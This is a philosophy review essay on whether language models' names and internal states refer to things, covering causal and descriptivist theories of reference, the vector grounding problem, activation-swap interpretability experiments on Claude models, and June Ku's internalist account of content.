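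Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to show that a model's names refer even if it has no mental states at all. People use familiar names quite automatically, so he thinks later uses of a name keep its reference as long as the speaker does not intend to change it. A model without intentions meets that condition, but so do ants, and when a name is first learned, something must also connect the new uses to earlier ones. People usually make this connection by intending to use the name as others do. Koch argues that a model's design makes it instead, because engineers built the model to use words as its training text does. He thinks Kripke could accept this, since the point of requiring the intention was to exclude people like the man who names his aardvark "Napoleon".

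Some causal theories rely more heavily on mental states than Kripke's does. On Evans's theory, roughly, a name refers to the main causal source of the information speakers associate with it. Evans took this information to consist of mental states such as beliefs. Koch suggests that a language model's counterpart to this information is its stored data about which words occur near the name. These data come from human writing, so the name, as the model uses it, would refer to the main source of the writers' beliefs. Koch extends his argument to words such as "water", "money" and "point guard", which people can introduce with examples and pass on as they do names.

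Koch had said that models use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learn from. Green (2025) doubts this in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, because a model represents words by lists of numbers based on where they occur, which is not how people appear to learn a language. Koch (2025) replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he meant the use of the words, not the mechanism behind it. He is right on this point, because two people can use "Peano" to refer to the same man however differently their brains work.

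Green prefers an argument that does not rely on Kripke's chain. He starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of the phatic act. Someone who knows some Swahili grammar but no vocabulary can say "Mbwa anabweka" while treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. Her words mean that the dog barks, even though she does not know this. Dust that settles into the same letters means nothing, because grammar played no part in forming the pattern. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have the usual meanings.

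Koch answers that a phatic act requires the speaker to intend her words as words of a certain language. In an example he takes from Searle, an American soldier captured by Italian troops recites a line of German poetry he does not understand, hoping to pass for a German. According to Koch, the soldier performs a phatic act only if he means to utter a German sentence. Green's proposal therefore needs intentions after all, unless Green can show that grammatical sensitivity is enough. Even if it is, grammar does not determine whom a shared name refers to, since "Tom Jones" is a noun phrase whether it refers to the singer or to the hero of Fielding's novel.

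Shared names are also a problem for Koch. Suppose a user tells a model she has called her aardvark "Napoleon" and asks what Napoleon should eat, and the model recommends termites. In that answer, "Napoleon" plainly stands for the aardvark. Koch allows for this, since he thinks a model can pick up a name from a user and keep its reference for the rest of the chat. But then the model's design does not prevent it from switching between uses of a name, and something has to determine which use a particular answer continues, as intentions do in people.

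Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that context can take the place of intentions. When a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the surrounding words help to show whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. Researchers have found that the language model BERT represents different senses of an ambiguous word in different regions of its internal space. If such a difference explains why a model recommends termites in one conversation and describes the battle of Austerlitz in another, it does part of what an intention does. This leaves open whether such internal states are about anything.

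Sometimes there is no earlier use to continue. Language models can make up references, and one might cite a non-existent article by a "J. Smith". Its training text probably mentions many people called J. Smith, but it would be odd to say that the model had falsely credited one of them with the article. This resembles Kripke's example of a teacher who makes up a claim about "George Smith". So a string of letters can have a history and still not refer. Koch needs to explain when a model passes on a name and when it only reproduces one. Saying that the model was built to use words as people do does not explain this.

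### Designers' intentions

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks that a model's names can refer, but not through Kripke's chains. In his view, Koch misunderstands training, because a model takes in text only as data about which words are likely to follow which, not as statements about people. Someone counting how often "and" occurs in a philosopher's books would likewise be using them only as data.

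Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's answers about how it works. But according to those answers, the chatbot cannot observe its own workings and only repeats public documents about them, so the evidence is second-hand at best. Another of its answers was that its words "inherit their referential networks from human sources", which is closer to Koch's view than to Wheeler's. Both sides of the debate accept that training adjusts a model to predict text, so that claim does not depend on the chatbot's answers. They disagree about whether such training can pass on reference, and a description of the mechanism does not settle this.

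Training a model also differs from counting words. We can't learn a book's subject by counting how often "and" occurs in it, but what a model learns about "Peano" depends in detail on what people wrote about Peano, and they wrote much of it because of what he did. There is therefore still a causal connection between Peano and what the model learns, although it may not be one of Kripke's chains.

Wheeler bases reference on designers' intentions. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, and their bank sends automatic messages to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either of them, but each message refers to one of them because that customer filled in a form and the bank's programmers and employees intended the system to address customers by name. A thermostat's display of "70.3 F" is true when the thermostat works properly, because people designed it to show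 the temperature. Wheeler thinks that designers likewise built language models to give true and relevant answers, and that successful design gives those answers truth values. On this view, the same output from a model that came about by accident, without human text or designers, would be neither true nor false.

He adds that Searle's account more or less fits how ChatGPT treats names, since it associates each name with a detailed set of descriptions. He means the account of a name's meaning that he finds in Searle's 1958 article, not the theory of intentional content. But if a model's names referred to whatever fit the descriptions, Kripke's objection would apply to the model too. In the story about Schmidt, the training text would credit Gödel with the proof, so the model's "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt. It seems better to say that the model had repeated a false story about Gödel. The descriptions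 may explain how a model selects its words, but the designers' intention has to determine whom the words refer to.

No designer had Peano in particular in mind when forming this intention. At most, the designers intended the model to use each name for the person others use it for. This is very close to Searle's parasitic content, except that the speaker's builders have the thought, rather than the speaker. It is also the intention that Kripke required of someone who learns a name. Wheeler and Koch are therefore closer than they appear. Wheeler concedes that a model's words would have no meaning if people had not produced its training text intentionally, and Koch relies on what engineers built the model to do. Searle could accept the result as a case of derived intentionality without granting that the model understands anything.

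It is less certain that designers have exactly this intention. In the first stage of training, they reward a model for predicting text, whether the text is a biography, a novel or a lie, so a model can be working as intended when it continues a story about an invented person. In later training, people also reward honest and helpful answers, which is closer to what Wheeler describes. His account is therefore more convincing for a finished chatbot answering a factual question than for a model that has only learned to predict text.

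### Meaning without mental content

Looking for a suitable intention may give mental states too large a role. Evans distinguished producers from consumers in the practice of using a name. Producers know the bearer and can recognise him, whereas consumers pick up the name from others and contribute no information of their own. A consumer's use of the name still refers to the person the producers know. A language model could be a consumer of nearly every name it uses. The practice it draws on already connects "Peano" with Peano, whatever mental states the model has or lacks.

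Millikan's account of function allows a similar answer. People kept using "Peano" because it helped them talk about one man, and a copy of the word may have the same function even if whatever produced the copy has no thoughts about him. On both approaches, language can have meaning in a particular use even if the system that produces it has no mental content.

This is a good reason not to infer from the Chinese Room that a model's output is meaningless. People outside can learn from the room's Chinese sentences whether the man ate his hamburger, even though the person inside understands none of them. But the practices Evans and Millikan described depend on people who have thoughts about the things they name. Searle could therefore accept that words keep their meaning in a system that understands nothing, while insisting that they first got it from minds. We also still need an account of when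 a model takes part in a practice, since the made-up J. Smith shows that it can produce a familiar name without doing so.

### New names

Inheriting an old name is easier to explain than introducing a new one. In a 2024 paper, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this difficulty the novel reference problem. It is a problem for a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models, like printing presses or photocopiers, pass on content without creating any. Models do produce sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that a new sentence can still inherit its meaning from human text. This explanation does not work when a model uses a new name for something that nobody had named.

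Suppose a user shows a model an unsigned letter, and the model starts calling the writer "Martha" for convenience. The name is common in its training text, but none of those uses referred to this person. If the user then asks whether Martha was married, the user seems to have borrowed the name's reference from the model, and the question has a true answer even if nobody ever finds it.

Koch allows that a model could introduce a name with a description, as an astronomer introduced "Neptune". The words in "the person who wrote this letter" may inherit their meaning from human text and together pick out one person, but they alone do not make "Martha" a name for her. In Kripke's examples, somebody decides to use the name for whatever fits the description, and a system without mental states cannot decide. If the user makes that decision when she starts using the name, then "Martha" referred to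 nobody until she did, and nothing the model wrote about Martha in a text that no one read would be true or false. Designers could supply the missing intention only if they intended the model to introduce names as people do, not just to use existing ones correctly.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem would disappear if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has such states if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. An interpretationist could say that the model intended "Martha" to stand for the writer of the letter, because this explains why it keeps using the name for her. This need not imply that the model is conscious or especially intelligent. Mandelkern and Linzen report another argument from Lederman and Mahowald's paper, that models are outside our speech communities but their words refer because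 models are causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible. This may explain how old words keep their meaning, but not how a new name gets a bearer.

Searle would have rejected the interpretationist answer. He held that attributing thoughts to a system could be useful for explaining its behaviour without being evidence of original intentionality, since people also find it convenient to say that a thermostat thinks the room is too cold. But if a model can have intentional content, his theory easily describes the case of the letter, because representing someone as the writer of this letter would be enough for the model to name her. Whether the model has such content depends on what happens inside it between reading the letter and writing "Martha".

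## Whether a language model's internal states are about things

On Searle's theory, a language model could make "Martha" a name for the unknown writer of a letter if one of its internal states represented her as the person who wrote that letter. But these states are long lists of numbers, and it is not obvious how they could be about a person or anything else.

### From symbols to vectors

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem for an older kind of AI, in which programs applied explicit rules to symbols and people supplied the meanings. He asked how the symbols could have a meaning that did not depend on anyone's interpretation, and called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more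 characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish this question from the one Searle raised with the Chinese Room in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Searle asked about understanding, which he thought no program could produce. Harnad asked only whether a program's symbols could have meaning, regardless of what the program understood, and he thought the problem had a solution.

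He proposed connecting the symbols with the senses. An iconic representation would preserve the shape that an object projects onto a sensor, and a categorical representation would record the features that distinguish, for example, horses from other animals. He expected neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, to supply both. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation with another. If a symbol means *horse* because of its link with an image of a horse, something must still make the image about horses. If the image is about horses because it resembles them, then that resemblance, rather than the link between symbol and image, provides the connection with the world.

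Language models are neural networks, but many learn from text alone. A model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions of text, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors are therefore less arbitrary than the symbols of older programs, but they seem to reflect only how words occur with other words. The model seems to be in the same position as the learner with the dictionary, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

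Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the same worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands exchange messages in English through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its signal for "coconut" seems to mean something only to the people who read it. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the change. There is then no longer a reason to expect the octopus to fail at anything, and the only remaining question is whether its signals are about coconuts.

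Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for at least five things. Referential grounding connects a representation to what it stands for. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and movement, relational grounding to other words (as "bachelor" to "unmarried"), and epistemic grounding to a store of facts, such as the medical rules in a program for diagnosing infections. In communicative grounding, speakers make sure they understand each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

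### A link to the world and a function

In the final version of their article, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt the kind of theory that Millikan developed for animals. An internal state is about something if it meets two conditions:

- It stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing.
- A history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.

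A tree's rings meet the first condition but not the second, because neither evolution nor learning kept them for showing the tree's age. The second condition also allows for error, as in Millikan's theory. Putnam objected that causal theories of reference are just more theory, and the same objection could be made to these two conditions, but Lewis's answer works here too.

Text-trained models can meet the first condition indirectly. People write that spiders have eight legs because they have seen it, and training on what they write changes the model's parameters. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes the route in similar terms: people's use of words to refer leaves traces in the relations between words, and training can turn these into stable numerical relations inside the model. In a summary of their argument for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people also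 learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments. They concede that models differ substantially from animals in depending completely on such intermediaries. Someone who sides with Harnad can say that a reader understands a book about quarks only because she learned simpler words by direct contact with things. This is true of readers, but it counts against the model only if every system has to make some contact of its own, which the two conditions do not require.

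For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a helpful chatbot. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In fine-tuning, engineers reward a model for accurate answers, among other things.
2. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.
3. Fine-tuning therefore preserves some internal states because they carry information about the world that helps the model to answer accurately.
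4. So these states have the function of carrying that information.

The third step needs more support than it gets. The reward often depends on what human raters believe to be accurate. If every rater thought that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, fine-tuning would favour the states that lead to this false answer. One could then say that the function of these states is to carry information about raters' beliefs, not about Peano. The same ambiguity arose over what the signal in the frog's visual system represents. A defender can reply that raters' beliefs matter to the explanation only because they usually match the facts. The argument is stronger where the reward does not depend on opinion, for example when it depends on whether a program written by the model runs correctly.

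More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because tracking them helps it predict the next move. Experiments on such models indicate that they encode positions and that the encoding affects their output. This is good evidence that prediction can favour states that track something the text never mentions. But the sequence of moves determines the position, so a sceptic can regard the position as just a complicated fact about the text. Gödel's date of birth is different, because no arrangement of words determines it.

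Another option is to ignore history and identify a state's function with what it now contributes to the tasks people use the model for. Researchers who study a model's internals usually want to know this anyway. On this approach, an exact copy of a model would have the same contents as the original, even if the copy arose by chance, like Davidson's Swampman. But the standard of success would then depend on users' purposes, so Searle could say that the content is derived.

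Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from the two conditions that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's states to be about things. A model that takes in images may still represent only patterns of pixels if its training never favoured states for carrying information about the things pictured. A language model that passes commands to a robot does not acquire new content merely because the robot moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement, so that at least some of the system's states persist because they help it choose successful actions.

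Two readers of the blog post thought the conditions were too easy to meet. Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller so that it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that a controller's states have some simple content, because they claim only that a system's states can be about things even if the system has no mind, doesn't understand language and isn't conscious. Stegemann's objection is about understanding, which they don't attribute to language models either. Kryszak's is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped that content would distinguish language models from much simpler machines.

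### Finding a state and showing that the model uses it

Applying any such theory requires knowing which internal states carry which information. A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations (the vectors it computes as it processes a text) to predict some feature, such as the language of a passage. If the probe succeeds on new passages, the activations carry information about that feature.

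Decoding a feature from a model's activations with a probe does not yet show that the model represents the feature. Activations carry information about many things, and the researcher chooses which one the probe looks for. The probe may find information that the model never uses. If nothing in the model depends on a state, the state cannot cause a mistake, so it cannot be in error. Researchers therefore change the state and check whether the output changes as it should if the model represented the feature differently. In an early study of this kind, Li and colleagues used a model's middle layers to decode an unstated intermediate step in answering a question, and changed the model's answer by altering that step.

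Gurnee and colleagues (2026), a team at the AI company Anthropic, carried out a much larger set of interventions for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mostly with the company's Claude models from 2025. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer ℓ and position t in the text there is an activation vector h. The researchers measured how a small change in h affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

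J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

They then put the product J_ℓh through the model's own last step, which turns the final layer into a score for every token. This gives a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model output, now or later. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of derivatives.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. In its middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in the space of activations. The researchers exchanged the amounts of activation along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else alone. If V is the matrix whose two columns are these directions, V⁺ its pseudoinverse, and c = V⁺h the pair of amounts, the new activation is

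h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. The model's top answer changed to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

The researchers repeated this with 50 questions that have an unstated middle step. The exchange produced the answer that fit the new middle step in 54 per cent of trials on the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also checked whether the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6". If it did, exchanging the animals should take effect at the same depth as exchanging the answers. It took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

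If a state represents France, the model should also be able to use it to answer more than one question. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" inside the model on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across a wider set of countries, months, animals and number words, the same kind of swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the direction for a number word may not be the one the model uses when it calculates.

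Another experiment shows that finding information in a model's activations does not establish that the model uses it for a given task. The model read eight passages that did not name the language they were written in, and the researchers replaced each language's name with another in the model's activations, such as "Spanish" with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into it. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so reading the activations alone would have given no reason to suspect that this state made no difference to continuing the passage or detecting the inserted sentence.

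The team found a similar pattern when they looked for the unstated middle step by averaging the activations from prompts that implied it. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in the resulting vector lay along the directions the lens identifies. Yet swapping just this part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, while swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the lens directions fixed. Most of what correlated with the middle step therefore contributed little to the answer.

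### Spiders or the word "spider"

Gurnee and colleagues present these experiments as a study of conscious access. In people, consciously accessible information is what they can report and reason with at will, unlike the information that guides their posture without their noticing. The experiments also bear on reference, because they identify states that do some of what we would expect a thought about spiders to do. The model can use the same state to answer several different questions, and replacing that state leads to a wrong answer that is consistent with the replacement.

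The experiments do not show what connects the state with spiders. The researchers label a direction "spider" because it disposes the model to produce the word "spider", and the prompts and answers are also text. Suppose someone reinterprets all the words by permuting what they refer to, as Putnam did with cats and cherries. The sentence "An ant has six legs" keeps its truth value, and every exchange succeeds or fails as before. Anyone who doubts that the model's words refer will have the same doubt about states that the researchers identify by those words.

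On a theory like Coelho Mollo and Millière's, this is no objection, because the connection with spiders comes from the history of the text and the training. The theory also needs evidence about which states affect the model's output, and the experiments provide it. But they show what a state does in the finished model, while the second condition concerns why training preserved it. A state's present role is good evidence of why training preserved it only if the state played a similar role during training and was reinforced for that reason.

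These results also fall short of what the letter example requires. To name the letter's writer, the model would have to represent somebody as *the person who wrote this letter*. The lens shows only separate words, and Gurnee and colleagues note that a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the concepts combine. The words "person", "wrote" and "letter" would fit the recipient as well as the writer, if the recipient also writes letters. The model may well have further structure that distinguishes the two, but the lens cannot detect it.

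### Consciousness, function and alien contents

Even a complete account of that structure would not have satisfied Searle, who held that thought requires causal powers like the brain's. Philosophers who base content on experience would ask whether the model has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. They studied access, which they define by its function, and say its relation to subjective experience is disputed. On Kriegel's version of the experience-based view, a model without experiences could still have contents that an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it, but those contents would be derived.

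The functional and teleological theories have the advantage that the experiments can count for or against them. Researchers can investigate whether training favoured a state for the information it carries, even if the answer is hard to find. Searle's requirement is harder to test because he did not say which causal powers of the brain matter. His view therefore gives little guidance about any particular state of a model. This does not refute him, since what produces thought might be hard to identify.

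Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further than Coelho Mollo and Millière. They argue that sophisticated language models are full cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that this is unusually broad, as most people who defend or deny mental states in models focus on a particular capacity. Cappelen and Dever reject arguments that start from low-level details, such as the claim that a model "just" predicts text. They also answer arguments that models lack something necessary for thought, such as grounding, a body or intrinsic intentionality. They reply either that models have it or that it is not necessary, often by comparing models with the wide range of human abilities. For instance, one might argue that a person who has never been able to move can still think about horses, so thinking about horses cannot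 require movement. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of the discussion.

In earlier work, Cappelen and Dever proposed an externalism adapted to AI. Kripke and other externalists wrote about human speakers, so their theories include human features such as a speaker's intention to keep a name's reference. Cappelen and Dever ask what such a feature contributes to the theory, and then look for something in an AI system that contributes the same. Koch did much the same when he substituted a model's design for the intention. The danger is describing the contribution so abstractly that almost anything makes it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest useful tests for any theory of content in neural networks. Such a theory should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which internal states have the content, and help to predict what happens when researchers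 intervene on them.

Both pairs of authors allow that a model's contents might be alien, meaning that they do not match any human concept. Training rewards a model for predicting text and pleasing raters, and the features of the world that help most with these tasks may not be ones people have words for. This possibility is hard to test with a method that describes every state in human vocabulary. At some positions in a text, the lens produced words that Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of. They do not know whether these words were noise, stood for concepts with no single-word name, or stood for something else they failed to recognise.

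If the contents of a model's internal states are unlike those of human thoughts, Searle's account of names does not carry over easily to models. The state that leads a model to write "Gödel" might track some feature shared by logicians, Viennese exiles and a certain style of biography, and that feature might not fit any one person. The word could still refer to Gödel because of its history, but the model's internal content would not fix its reference.

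### June Ku's internalist proposal

A detailed internalist account of content comes from June Ku, who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people value. To give an AI the goal of satisfying someone's values, one must be able to say what those values are about. Ku's aim is to define this precisely enough to write it as a computer program. She assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the human brains in it, so the program is a definition and not something that anyone could run. Her account has two stages:

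1. The program looks for the decision algorithm that a brain implements. This describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences, and must match the brain's causal structure, make the person reasonably coherent and rational, and be as simple as possible.
2. It then assigns contents to the states of this algorithm. Sense data, which are the basic sensory states, refer to their own occurrence. All other contents are logical and causal combinations of these.

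Suppose that a woman watches a bell swing and hears it ring. Let s be the visual datum and r the auditory one, which to begin with refer only to themselves. To refer to the bell, she needs a content such as "the thing that causes s and r". Ku holds that she has this content if attributing it explains her reasoning and behaviour better than attributing contents about s and r alone. The test is whether she reasons as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal models requires. That theory distinguishes observing that something has happened from making it happen, which Pearl writes as "do". If the woman shuts her eyes, she removes s, but she should still expect to hear the bell:

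P(r | do(not s)) = P(r)

A woman who sees a bell swinging and hears it ring should expect both the swinging and the sound to stop if someone grips the bell. A creature that had only learned to associate the sight with the sound would expect silence whenever it shut its eyes. The woman's expectations make sense if she takes the sight and the sound to have a common cause.

This resembles Searle's causal self-reference, but Ku does not build causation into every experience. A creature can refer to outside things only if it reasons in a certain way, and the simplest creatures refer only to their own sensory states. This avoids an objection to Searle, who had to insist that even a dog's experience includes a condition about its cause. Ku calls her view neo-descriptivist and, like Chalmers, uses intensions. On this view, the two Oscars can share an intension for "water" and still refer to different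 liquids, because different liquids cause their sense data.

One critic objected with the example of a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the temperature changes and opens or closes a switch. If the switch controls a heater, the thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping the room warm, but if it controls an air conditioner, the same device seems to have a different goal, so nothing inside the device determines which goal it has. The critic thought people were similar. An AI that first met a human with a wire stimulating the pleasure centres of his brain might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states, while one that met humans in their ancestral surroundings might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy children. Since the brains would be nearly the same in both cases, the critic concluded that people's surroundings must help to determine what they want.

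Ku replied that the thermostat refers, at most, to its own sensory state, such as how far the strip has bent. This content stays the same whatever the thermostat is wired to. People can refer to things outside themselves because, unlike the thermostat, they reason about the causes of their sensory states.

The reply is convincing about reference, since it explains why a person's thoughts can refer to more than a thermostat's states can, without appealing to differences in their surroundings. It leaves the thermostat's goal undetermined, but a strip of metal may have too little structure to have a goal. Ku can also answer the example of the wire. Her program considers how a brain would respond to all possible inputs, so the surroundings in which the AI first finds the brain don't matter, as long as years of stimulation haven't changed those responses.

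The critic then objected that a being that could predict every particle in a brain would have no need to attribute beliefs or desires to it, and asked for whom Ku's attribution is the "better explanation". Ku's answer to a similar worry was that physical states really are intentional states if they play the right role. She defines that role by combining Daniel Dennett's idea of explaining a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it with Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation. Chalmers's account excludes interpretations that do not match what goes on inside the system. If several remain, Ku chooses the simplest, but how simple an algorithm is depends partly on the language used to describe it. The interpreter's standards therefore do affect the result, but much less than the critic feared, because the brain's causal structure limits which interpretations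 are possible.

Ku designed her account for human brains. If it were applied to a language model, the tokens the model receives would take the place of sense data. A model that had learned only which tokens go together would refer, at best, to tokens. To refer to Gödel, it would have to treat what it reads about him as the effect of something other than text. For example, if two independent biographies give the same date of birth, the model should expect a misprint in one to leave the other unchanged, but it should expect both to differ if Gödel had been born in another year. The experiments with spiders and ants show which subject the model reasons about, but they do not test whether it distinguishes that subject from the texts. If a model passed such tests, and its internal states explained why, Ku's theory would give it a content close to Searle's parasitic one: the man whose life caused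 people to write these things under the name "Gödel".
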